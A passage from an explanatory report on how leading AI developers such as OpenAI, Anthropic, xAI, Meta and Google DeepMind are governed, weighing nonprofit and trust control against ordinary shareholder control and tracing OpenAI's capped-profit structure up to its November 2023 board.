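# Corporate governance at the leading AI developers: rival structures and whether ordinary shareholder control is adequate

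## How companies are normally governed, and who controls the leading AI developers

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. Most large companies follow similar rules, but the frontier developers, whose AI models are among the most capable, mostly do not. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, has belonged to SpaceX, his rocket company, since February 2026. At Meta, which owns Facebook, one founder can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

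These arrangements only make sense against the standard model, in which the people who put up the money choose the people in charge.

### The chain of control

An ordinary share in a company gives its owner part of any profit the company pays out, part of the price if someone buys the whole company, and one vote. Shareholders vote, normally once a year, to elect the board of directors, which has final legal authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires the other managers and runs the business. The board also approves the budget and the largest deals.

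Shareholder control means this ordinary rule: the owners of voting shares elect the board, with votes in proportion to the shares they hold. The seats need not come out in the same proportion. At most US companies all the shares vote on every seat, so an owner with 51% of the votes can fill the whole board and an owner with 49% can fill none of it. (Hence the odd-looking 50.1% that Anthropic's founders hold, of which more below.)

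Delaware law puts a company's board, rather than its shareholders, in charge of management. That law governs most large US companies, including the commercial companies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who owned a fifth of Alphabet could not order Google DeepMind to delay a model, but could vote for different directors, vote on a few fundamental changes such as a merger, sue, or sell the shares.

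### What directors owe, and why judges mostly leave them alone

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care to the company and those it is run for. Loyalty requires directors to act for the company's benefit rather than their own, so a director who steers a contract to a relative's firm breaches the duty of loyalty. Care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide.

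An ordinary company is run for its shareholders. In other kinds of organisation, directors owe the same duties to other people or to a stated purpose. A nonprofit has no owners and must spend whatever it earns on a stated purpose. OpenAI made commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and in return the state did not object to its restructuring. The memorandum records that directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to the public it exists to benefit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance owners' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public purpose. The commercial companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs.

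These rules are less strict than they sound. When a shareholder sues over a business decision, US courts apply the business judgment rule, presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision would serve the company. The shareholder has to rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that a director stood to gain personally or that the board was grossly careless in gathering information. Otherwise the judge does not consider whether the decision was a good one.

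*Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 baseball case, is the usual teaching example. Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs, refused to install floodlights, so the team played no night games at home and gave up the ticket sales that other teams earned from them. A minority shareholder sued, alleging that Wrigley thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. The Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because the shareholder had alleged no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest.

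Judges have practical reasons for this restraint. They are not business people, and they see each decision only after it has gone wrong, when a reasonable risk looks like negligence. Directors who had to pay for honest mistakes would also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies. Shareholders can also vote directors out instead of suing them. This reason is weaker at a company whose ordinary shareholders lack that power, but the presumption applies there too.

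Under this rule, the board of an ordinary company with no public purpose in its charter could hold back a new AI model for three months because its testers were worried, and it would very probably win any shareholder lawsuit. It could argue that a disaster would cost the company more than the delay. Fear of such lawsuits is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to abandon the standard governance model. Shareholder votes put more serious pressure on the board, because shareholders who dislike the delay can elect directors who will end it.

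### How startups trade control for money

A new company usually begins with founders who own all the shares and sit on the board themselves. They then sell stakes in successive rounds to venture capital firms, which invest in young companies. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) sets out the usual terms. The investors get preferred shares, which carry privileges that the founders' common shares lack. Preferred shareholders get their money back before common shareholders do, often with some protection if the company later sells shares at a lower price. They can often elect one or more directors and veto certain major decisions. The investor who leads a round typically buys 30% to 80% of it, sets the price and asks for a board seat.

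After a few funding rounds, the investors as a group often hold most of the votes, so they can control the board and replace the chief executive or push for a sale. Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit over the startup NetScaler, where one venture firm ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%. Early investors can also lose their position if growth disappoints and the company has to raise money at a lower share price. The new investors may then insist that earlier ones exchange their preferred shares for common shares, and may install their own board.

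Founders accept this because they need the money, and frontier developers need far more of it than other startups. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total Anthropic had raised by October 2026 at $141 billion. On standard terms, investors would have gained control of the board for much less.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes Anthropic's seven-seat board shortly before the company went public. Common shareholders elected two directors, the siblings and co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei. Preferred investors elected only one, Yasmin Razavi, which is very little by venture standards. The other four seats, one of them vacant, belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), the body of trustees without a financial stake.

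An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director more power. Certain matters, listed in an agreement that the company never published, needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. On a full board of seven, 61% means five people, so the Trust's four directors could not have approved such a matter alone. loops suspects that a separate private agreement still gives the investors' director some powers. Startups' charters are public but their side agreements usually are not, so outsiders can more easily learn how many board seats investors control than which decisions they can veto.

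### What a stock market listing changes

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. In the United States, the company first discloses its finances, risks and governance rules in a registration statement, Form S-1, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator. At the IPO, venture investors' preferred shares normally convert into common shares and lose their reserved board seats and vetoes. Pension funds, index funds and members of the public can then buy shares and vote, and the company must report its results every quarter. A hedge fund can buy a stake and campaign for new directors, and a rival can try to buy enough shares to take control.

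Stock exchanges add their own requirements. Nasdaq, where both Anthropic and SpaceX applied to list, normally requires most directors to be independent of management. But it exempts any "controlled company", where a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. InvestingLive (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing that the company would have that status after its offering, and Anthropic has it too. OpenAI, which has not listed, is under a stricter rule for now because it promised California's Attorney General that most directors of its commercial company would be independent.

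Founders who want to raise money from the public while keeping control use multi-class shares, which are kinds of stock in one company that carry different votes or different rights to money. If a founder holds ten of a company's 100 shares with ten votes each, and the other 90 shares carry one vote each, the founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. Under the majority voting described above, that is enough to elect the entire board.

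Technology companies have for years given founders shares with extra votes, as Facebook did when it listed in 2012. Even then, the board usually keeps a formal power to dismiss the founder as chief executive, but SpaceX's filing appears to remove that power, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Large investors dislike unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association whose members include public pension funds, objected to SpaceX's plan on two grounds (CII, 2026). First, the shares that Musk mostly holds carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. Second, the holders of those ten-vote shares may elect 51% of the directors for as long as any such share exists, so Musk could keep his majority on the board without a majority of all the votes.

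### Who elects the board at five developers

The table gives the position in December 2026. The entry for xAI follows documents from May and June, when SpaceX was preparing to list.

| Developer | Who elects the board | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the commercial company | Other shareholders have a limited power to remove directors and none to choose them |
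| Anthropic | The Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest | The founders hold 50.1% of the shareholders' vote, so they can fill the remaining seats |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board, which has final authority over the lab | Two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes through ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the votes |
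| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Musk, with 85.1% of the votes before the listing, can elect the entire board |

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026 and confirms that Musk can fill the whole board. The 85.1% figure comes from the company's first public filing, as summarised in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). xAI therefore has no separate public shareholders, and neither does Google DeepMind. Investors interested in either lab have to buy shares in a much larger business that mostly does other things.

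According to OpenAI's page *Our structure*, its Foundation appoints all the directors and can replace them at any time. The campaign group Not For Private Gain notes in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. OpenAI has been preparing for ordinary outside shareholders. In July 2026 it named two bank chiefs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to its boards, and it may list its shares in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

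Anthropic went public first, and the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) covered the listing in November. The division of votes in the table comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted five classes of common stock, one of which the public could buy. The table may overstate the Trust's power. Mowshowitz concluded from the same filing that the founders will largely run the company, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust.

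The rows for Alphabet and Meta look the most conventional. A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists Meta as a public for-profit company and Google DeepMind as part of one. Both descriptions are legally correct, but they omit the founders' votes. Outside shareholders could not easily install a board at any of the five developers against the wishes of the founders, the Foundation or the Trust. The group therefore has no developer under ordinary shareholder control to compare with the new structures.

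The companies also differ in who is at the top of the chain of control. At Meta, it is a person with a large fortune in the company's shares. At OpenAI, it is the Foundation's directors, and at Anthropic, it is the trustees. Both groups choose their own new members, and nobody outside them has a vote.

Some developers left the standard model, arguing mainly that shareholder control would give transformative AI to whoever can raise the most money. Transformative AI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Do the structures these developers built instead work any better, or are they too weak to resist investors, too unstable to last, or answerable to nobody?

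## The argument against leaving control with shareholders

Put in steps, the case against shareholder control runs like this:

1. Building frontier AI takes more money than founders, donors or early customers can provide, so a developer has to sell shares.
2. Under the ordinary rule each share carries a vote, so the investors who supply the money also acquire the votes.
3. Whoever has most of the votes elects the board, and the board directs the company.
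4. Control therefore goes to whoever supplies the most money, whatever their aims.
5. Transformative AI could badly harm people who own no part of the company, and investors have too little reason to count that harm.
6. The law does not yet make them count it.
7. So someone other than the investors should hold the deciding votes.

The argument against shareholder control combines two worries. One is that the wrong buyer could gain control, such as a rival, a hostile government, or a billionaire with strange views. The other is that ordinary investors, wanting only a good return, would take risks that everyone else would refuse. These worries need different remedies, because a government that screened buyers could keep out a hostile one but would not change how ordinary investors behave.

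### Who has made the argument, and in what words

The developers have mostly made this argument in pieces. OpenAI made an early part of it in its 2018 Charter, where it declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources, but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of benefiting everyone. Time reported in May 2024 that Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter before he left to co-found Anthropic. Once OpenAI began taking investors' money, it tried to limit what they expected in return. Its website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review.

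*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the Trust, gives a different reason and hardly mentions investors buying control. Anthropic's founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that laws and norms did not yet limit its developers as they limit the makers of other powerful technologies. They also believed that only a company at the forefront of technology and sales could lead on safety. They therefore wanted investors to earn a profit, but within a structure that committed the company to safety.

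Amodei gave Time a more economic explanation. He said markets handle many things well, but AI has externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. His examples were models that develop autonomy, threats to national security and disruption of the economy. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, described an everyday conflict between profit and safety. A company makes more money the longer it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they can test. Israel wanted a structure in which nobody could force the company to launch a model it was unsure about.

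In the letter to investors in Anthropic's listing documents, its founders call AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history". In its filings, the company foresees an era in which transformative AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over human activities (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). That January, Amodei had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the political maturity to use it.

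The prospectus also describes the seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026. The seven steps above do not support this further claim, because even if investors are unsuitable to be in charge, it does not follow that these seven people are suitable.

### How much money a developer needs

The need for capital is the easiest step to document. OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations and turned to investors because the donations fell short, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024). Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power by October 2026, by Mowshowitz's count. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted only future leases of computing capacity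 and infrastructure and arrived at $417 billion.

These are promises to pay, and Anthropic had used up little of its money. Mowshowitz found that it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A developer with enough revenue could one day pay for its own growth and stop selling shares. In 2024 Amodei told Time that Anthropic could "do more with less" than richer rivals. But $131 billion is only about a sixth of the $800 billion, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more computing power than it has ordered so far. It went back to investors in November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives the company's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale.

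### How investors' money becomes votes

An investor can get votes by buying new shares from the company or by buying existing shares from their owners. New shares cause dilution, the fall in an owner's percentage stake when a company issues shares to others. Suppose everyone agrees that a company is worth V, and investors then put in an amount I. The company is now worth V + I, since it has the new cash as well, and its earlier owners hold V/(V + I) of it. Someone who owned a fraction f beforehand now owns

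f × V/(V + I).

If founders own 60% of a company worth $80 million and it raises $20 million, the new investors get 20% of the enlarged company. The founders' stake falls to 60% × 80/100 = 48%, so they lose their majority in one round. If new investors get 20% of the company in each of four more rounds, the founders' stake shrinks by a fifth each time, whatever the valuations are.

| After round | Founders | Other early owners | New investors, all rounds |
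|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 25.6% | 36% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 20.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 24.6% | 16.4% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 19.7% | 13.1% | 67.2% |

With one vote per share, the new investors together hold most of the votes after the fourth round, as the table shows, and can elect the whole board. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that whoever supplies the most money holds control. This claim holds only if one investor owns a majority or several vote together.

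The formula also depends on the size of the investment relative to the company's value, so a large sum may buy only a small stake. KSL put Anthropic's expected valuation at listing at $1.5 trillion. At that price, $117 billion buys between 7% and 8% of the company, and an owner who started with 60% would still have more than 55%. Founders lose control through dilution mainly while a company is young and cheap, or later if it gets into trouble and has to sell shares at a low price.

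Buying existing shares is the quicker route, and Elon Musk took it at Twitter in 2022. Ortutay quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, who argues that even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing him would have breached their fiduciary duties because he had offered so much more than their advisers' valuation.

That may slightly overstate the law. Courts examine a board's response to a takeover more closely than its ordinary business decisions, but in 2011 a Delaware judge let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas company, block a bid they believed undervalued the company. On Gadinis's account, Twitter's directors could not have made that defence. They would have had to accept that the price was good and object to the buyer, which the directors of an ordinary company have little legal basis to do. The Twitter case is the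 closest thing to a real example of step 4 that the developers and their observers have offered.

But there is a good deal of evidence that investors will invest without getting control. By May 2024 Google and Amazon had together put about $6 billion into Anthropic, and Israel told Time that neither held voting shares. The 2026 filing keeps this approach through Class N, a class of nonvoting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Those shares generally gain a vote only when the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Public investors who bought at the listing did get one vote per share, but the founders can always win the elections.

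Even with these terms, the shares sold at $83, and Zinner records a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public-benefit status alone could lead some investors to discount the stock, and some may have done so.

Investors acquire votes when a company agrees to sell them, and a developer that many investors want to own can refuse. It may lose that power when it runs short of money. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time that Anthropic's board might one day have to choose between the company's collapse and a partnership with a big technology company on whatever terms it could get.

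### Why ordinary investors might accept too much risk

The externality argument applies even if the investors who control a company are decent people who want a return on their savings.

A company has to decide whether to launch a new model. With probability 1 − p the launch goes well and brings in a gain G. With probability p it causes a disaster, which does harm worth H in total. The company cannot lose H. It can lose only its assets, A, because after that it is bankrupt, and limited liability protects whatever else its shareholders own. Directors who think only of the owners' money will launch if

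(1 − p)G > pA.

Society as a whole would want the launch only if

(1 − p)G > pH.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a launch would gain a company $50 billion if it went well, but had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would wipe out the company's $500 billion in assets and do $20 trillion of harm in total. The expected gain is 99% of $50 billion, or $49.5 billion. The company's expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the owners expect to come out $44.5 billion ahead and launch. The expected loss to the whole world, including the company, is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, which exceeds the expected gain by about $150 billion.

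With these figures, the owners would go ahead at any risk below about 9%, while society would stop at 0.25%. Lawsuits cannot close the gap, because a court that held the company liable for all the damage could collect only $500 billion, leaving $19.5 trillion uncompensated. Either a rule has to stop the launch beforehand, or the person who decides has to care about H.

The model leaves out benefits to other people, which could reverse its answer. If the launch also led to cheaper medicines, and the gain to everyone came to more than about $202 billion, the launch would be worthwhile for society too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein stress that AI has large positive externalities as well as negative ones, and worry that nonprofit developers could be too cautious and delay the benefits. The model therefore shows that investors ignore effects on other people, and that this makes them reckless when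 the possible harm is enormous, but it does not prove that they always move too fast.

A bigger difficulty for the developers is that nothing in the inequality is peculiar to outside shareholders. A founder whose fortune is in the company's stock has the same G to gain and the same A to lose. Moving the votes from investors to founders changes the decision only if the founders care about strangers more than the investors do. Trustees without a financial stake are better placed, since they gain nothing from an early launch. (They also lose nothing if the company is needlessly slow.)

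A disaster would also damage the world investors live in, and limited liability would not protect them from that, so one might expect them to be careful.

### Amoral drift

Ordinary shareholder control may be inadequate because public companies tend to shed their social commitments over time, even when many of their shareholders want to keep them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described this problem in a 2017 paper and called it "amoral drift." *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains how this drift happens and applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

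The argument starts with a takeover bid for a company that refuses to sell a harmful product. The bidder would sell it, and offers shareholders more than the current share price. Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders care about the harm only to the extent that they feel responsible for it. When a company has very many shareholders, hardly any of them feel responsible, because one person's shares almost never decide whether the bid succeeds.

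A hypothetical shareholder owns 1,000 shares that trade at $100, and the bidder offers $110. She would give up $50,000 to keep the company clean, but her shares have only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, so refusing is worth $5 to her on average. If the bid succeeds without her and leaves her shares at their old price, refusing costs her $10,000, so she and other shareholders like her sell.

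Directors can foresee such a takeover, so they start selling the harmful product themselves to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without a bidder. Founders who want to prevent it can write the commitment into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes or entrench a board like that of a charitable foundation. Frontier developers have used versions of all three.

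But suppose the same woman is asked to vote on the product instead, and every shareholder gains $10 a share if the sale goes ahead. She gets her $10,000 only if the proposal passes, whichever way she votes. Because her vote has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she weighs $1 of profit against $5 of harm and votes no. Hart and Zingales want companies to serve "shareholder welfare", meaning everything shareholders care about, rather than the share price. Their theory is a much stronger reason to make takeovers difficult than to take away shareholders' votes.

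Protected votes also do not guarantee that a company will keep to its principles. When Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, its founders already held shares with extra votes. Ortutay notes that critics have since accused the company of abandoning the motto. If they are right, Google changed even though no bidder could have forced it to.

The Harvard Law Review chapter goes further and questions whether shareholders are the right group for AI companies to guard against. OpenAI's investors had no vote on its nonprofit board in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Employees with valuable stakes in the company threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor and supplier, and Altman returned within days. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". They have a large interest in future profits and can badly damage the company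 by withdrawing, so a structure that limits only shareholders' power leaves them as powerful as before.

### The case for shareholder control

Defenders of shareholder control usually begin by arguing that it restrains managers. Anyone who runs a company with other people's money may overpay themselves, stay in a job they do badly or pursue a personal interest while claiming a noble purpose. Shareholders lose money when that happens, so they have a reason to watch, and they can use their votes to intervene. They can judge roughly how the company is doing from its share price. A board whose task is to benefit humanity has no comparable measure and can justify almost any decision.

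Boards that choose their own successors are the extreme case. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that such boards face neither shareholder elections nor shareholder lawsuits, and that outsiders may be unable to correct them if they are self-dealing, incompetent or simply wrong about their mission. This objection gets stronger if AI is as powerful as the founders believe, because a bad chief executive whom nobody can remove could then do much more harm than at an ordinary company.

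Such boards have done better elsewhere than this reasoning predicts. Nonprofit foundations own large businesses in parts of Europe, especially Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe the evidence on these companies as mixed but fairly positive. They usually do as well financially as comparable ordinary companies, often with somewhat less risk and more stability. The scarcer evidence on social performance suggests that they do at least as well there too. So a lack of shareholder discipline need not ruin a company. But we can infer little from a record of steady business about how a foundation would handle a race to build transformative AI.

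The economist Milton Friedman made the classic argument about harm in 1970, that companies should pursue profit within rules that governments write. He argued that an executive who spends shareholders' money on social goals is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use it, without having been elected. By this reasoning, if some AI models are too dangerous to launch, a legislature should forbid every developer from launching them. A trust at one company can restrain only that company, which may hand the market to a less careful rival, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect such rivals to find it easier to raise money.

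Hart and Zingales reply that governments cannot write rules that capture every externality, and that some harms are much cheaper to avoid than to clean up, as when a company burns less coal instead of scrubbing the smoke afterwards. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that regulators know less than the companies do and that developers can move abroad.

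These reasons support restraint while the law catches up, but they don't justify relying on a company's structure permanently. Amodei also runs one of the companies the law would restrain. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, came to a view close to Friedman's on this point. They wrote in the Economist that self-regulation would be unenforceable under the pressure of such large profits, and that governments had to play an active part. An impressive structure may even do harm if it reassures regulators who would otherwise have acted, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein think is perhaps its greatest risk.

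A more recent defence of shareholder control starts from who the shareholders are. Many people now invest through index funds and pension funds that own a slice of nearly every listed company. One company's externality is often a loss elsewhere in such a portfolio. If $8 trillion of the $20 trillion in harm from the invented launch fell on listed companies, an investor who owned the same fraction of each would want the directors to wait, because the expected loss of $80 billion would outweigh the gain of $49.5 billion. Any harm to listed companies above about $5 trillion would be enough for this investor to prefer waiting.

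This is a serious point, especially against founder control, because founders with special votes can overrule these investors. But a portfolio's value does not reflect harm to people who own no shares, or deaths that leave profits unchanged. The same investors also own shares in the chip makers and cloud companies that gain from a fast launch. Fund managers, who cast most of the votes, compete on low fees, so they have little to spend on studying one developer's safety tests.

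The last objection is about legitimacy. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic's structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it concentrates authority in a small group whose judgments may shape the product for years. Colson told Time that he preferred Anthropic's arrangements to OpenAI's but considered both "extremely illegitimate" ways to govern the most advanced AI.

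Colson's complaint does not make shareholders the rightful rulers of AI, because no public elects them either and they vote in proportion to their wealth. But shareholder control does let outsiders intervene. Anyone with the money can buy a share, and a majority can replace a failing board against its will. Anthropic's own lawyers saw the value of this. Morley and colleagues explain that the lawyers let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe in case the trustees went wrong.

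### Which parts of the argument hold

AI developers need vast capital, at least until revenue covers their spending. Investors ordinarily get votes in return, and founders can lose control over several early funding rounds. But control would more often pass to many investors who seldom act together than to whoever supplies the most money. Their divisions would leave managers considerable freedom. Takeover by a single rich buyer is a real danger, but a company can guard against it and still let its shareholders elect the board.

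The externality argument is stronger. It holds even if nobody has bad aims, and neither lawsuits nor widely spread shareholdings fully answer it. Better laws might, and the case for special structures should weaken as those laws take effect.

The argument that someone other than shareholders should hold the deciding votes works only if the people the developers choose will consider harm to outsiders and can act on it when investors, employees and suppliers all want the opposite. The developers have mostly assumed that both conditions hold. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the first to have them tested.

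## Control by a nonprofit: OpenAI up to the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 with no shareholders. Its founders, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the engineer Greg Brockman, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter later defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They worried that Google, which owned DeepMind, would build AGI first and answer to its shareholders for how it used it. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes a 2015 message in which Altman wrote that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, but with pay like a startup's for the people who built it. Nonprofit ownership and startup pay turned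 out to be hard to combine.

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Its donors had committed $1 billion, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that, by OpenAI's own account, only about $130 million of the pledge arrived. Costs rose much faster than the founders had planned, because the most impressive AI systems needed the most computing power. Fortune (2019) reported that the computing bill for a single project, a system that played the video game Dota 2, probably ran into the millions. OpenAI had also paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016.

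A nonprofit can accept donations and take out loans, but it has no shares to sell, so OpenAI could not offer investors an ownership stake as other startups could. After the founders disagreed in 2017 over who would control a commercial version, and Musk left the board in early 2018, the remaining leaders looked for a structure between a nonprofit and an ordinary company. Altman later recalled someone telling him that not enough would happen at the first and too much at the second. By October 2019 he was predicting that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*, 2019).

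### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new commercial arm, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits. Investors and employees became limited partners, while the nonprofit kept the role of general partner.

Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), specialists in nonprofit law, traced the chain of control in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*. The nonprofit's board ran a partnership through a small, wholly owned company that acted as general partner. The partnership owned most of a further company, which the same small company managed and in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's own financial interest in the company at the bottom of this chain was 50% or less. Its control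 therefore came from partnership and management agreements that every investor had to accept, rather than from owning most of the business.

Those agreements put the nonprofit's mission, ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. OpenAI (2019) warned in a large purple box at the start of its paperwork that the partnership might never make a profit and that the general partner had no obligation to make one. The general partner could put all the company's cash back into research and pay investors nothing. In the operating agreement, OpenAI advised people to treat an investment as a donation and cautioned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

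Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including every payout. The directors also decided when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which mattered commercially because Microsoft's licence covered only earlier technology. Under its Charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first. It told investors that it would merge with such a project even if that cut their payouts to zero.

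In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman listed the nonprofit's control, the independent directors and the limits on profit among the provisions that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. He described humanity as the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary".

### How the cap would have divided a large profit

Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any returns above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and expected later ones to accept lower multiples because they would be taking less risk.

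Take an investor who put $10 million into the first round and received a right to 1% of all the profit the company would ever pay out. (The 1% is invented.) If total payouts come to D, the investor receives whichever is smaller:

1% × D, or 100 × $10 million = $1 billion.

Anything left over from the 1% goes to the nonprofit.

| Total paid out over the years | 1% of it | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
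|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

The cap has no effect until the company has paid out $100 billion. TechCrunch made a similar calculation when OpenAI announced the design, and reported concern that the profit was "limited" in name only. But some technology investments do return more than 100 times the amount invested. Nonprofit Quarterly repeated the example of Jeff Bezos, who reportedly invested $250,000 in Google in 1998. Those shares would have been worth more than $3 billion by 2019, and a 100-fold cap would have limited his return to $25 million.

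OpenAI capped its investors' returns in case the company became extremely valuable. Altman said in 2020 that a company that succeeded in building AGI might capture "all future value in the universe", and that one group of investors should not have that. Matt Levine, a financial columnist, estimated that the caps totaled about $272 billion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared that figure with talk of a $1 trillion listing. If OpenAI had eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at least $728 billion, based on Levine's estimate.

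OpenAI then weakened the cap before anyone had reached it. The Economist reported a rule change that would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the first investors' cap would have reached about 249 times their investment by 2029. In the $500 billion case above, the investor would then keep $2.49 billion instead of $1 billion, and the nonprofit's share would fall from $4 billion to $2.51 billion.

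Even at full strength, the cap did little to change incentives while stakes were worth far less than their limit. Their holders still gained from every rise in the company's value, as they would at an ordinary startup. Investors and employees therefore had most of the usual reasons to launch quickly, and OpenAI was relying on the nonprofit's directors to resist that pressure.

### November 2023

Those directors chose each other. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the board could add or remove members, and could do so in writing without notice or a formal meeting. In November 2023 the board had six members, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called unusually few for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Three ran the company: Altman (chief executive), Brockman (president and chairman) and Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three were outsiders: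 Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a Georgetown University research centre. Three more directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced. If they had stayed, removing Altman would have taken five votes instead of four.

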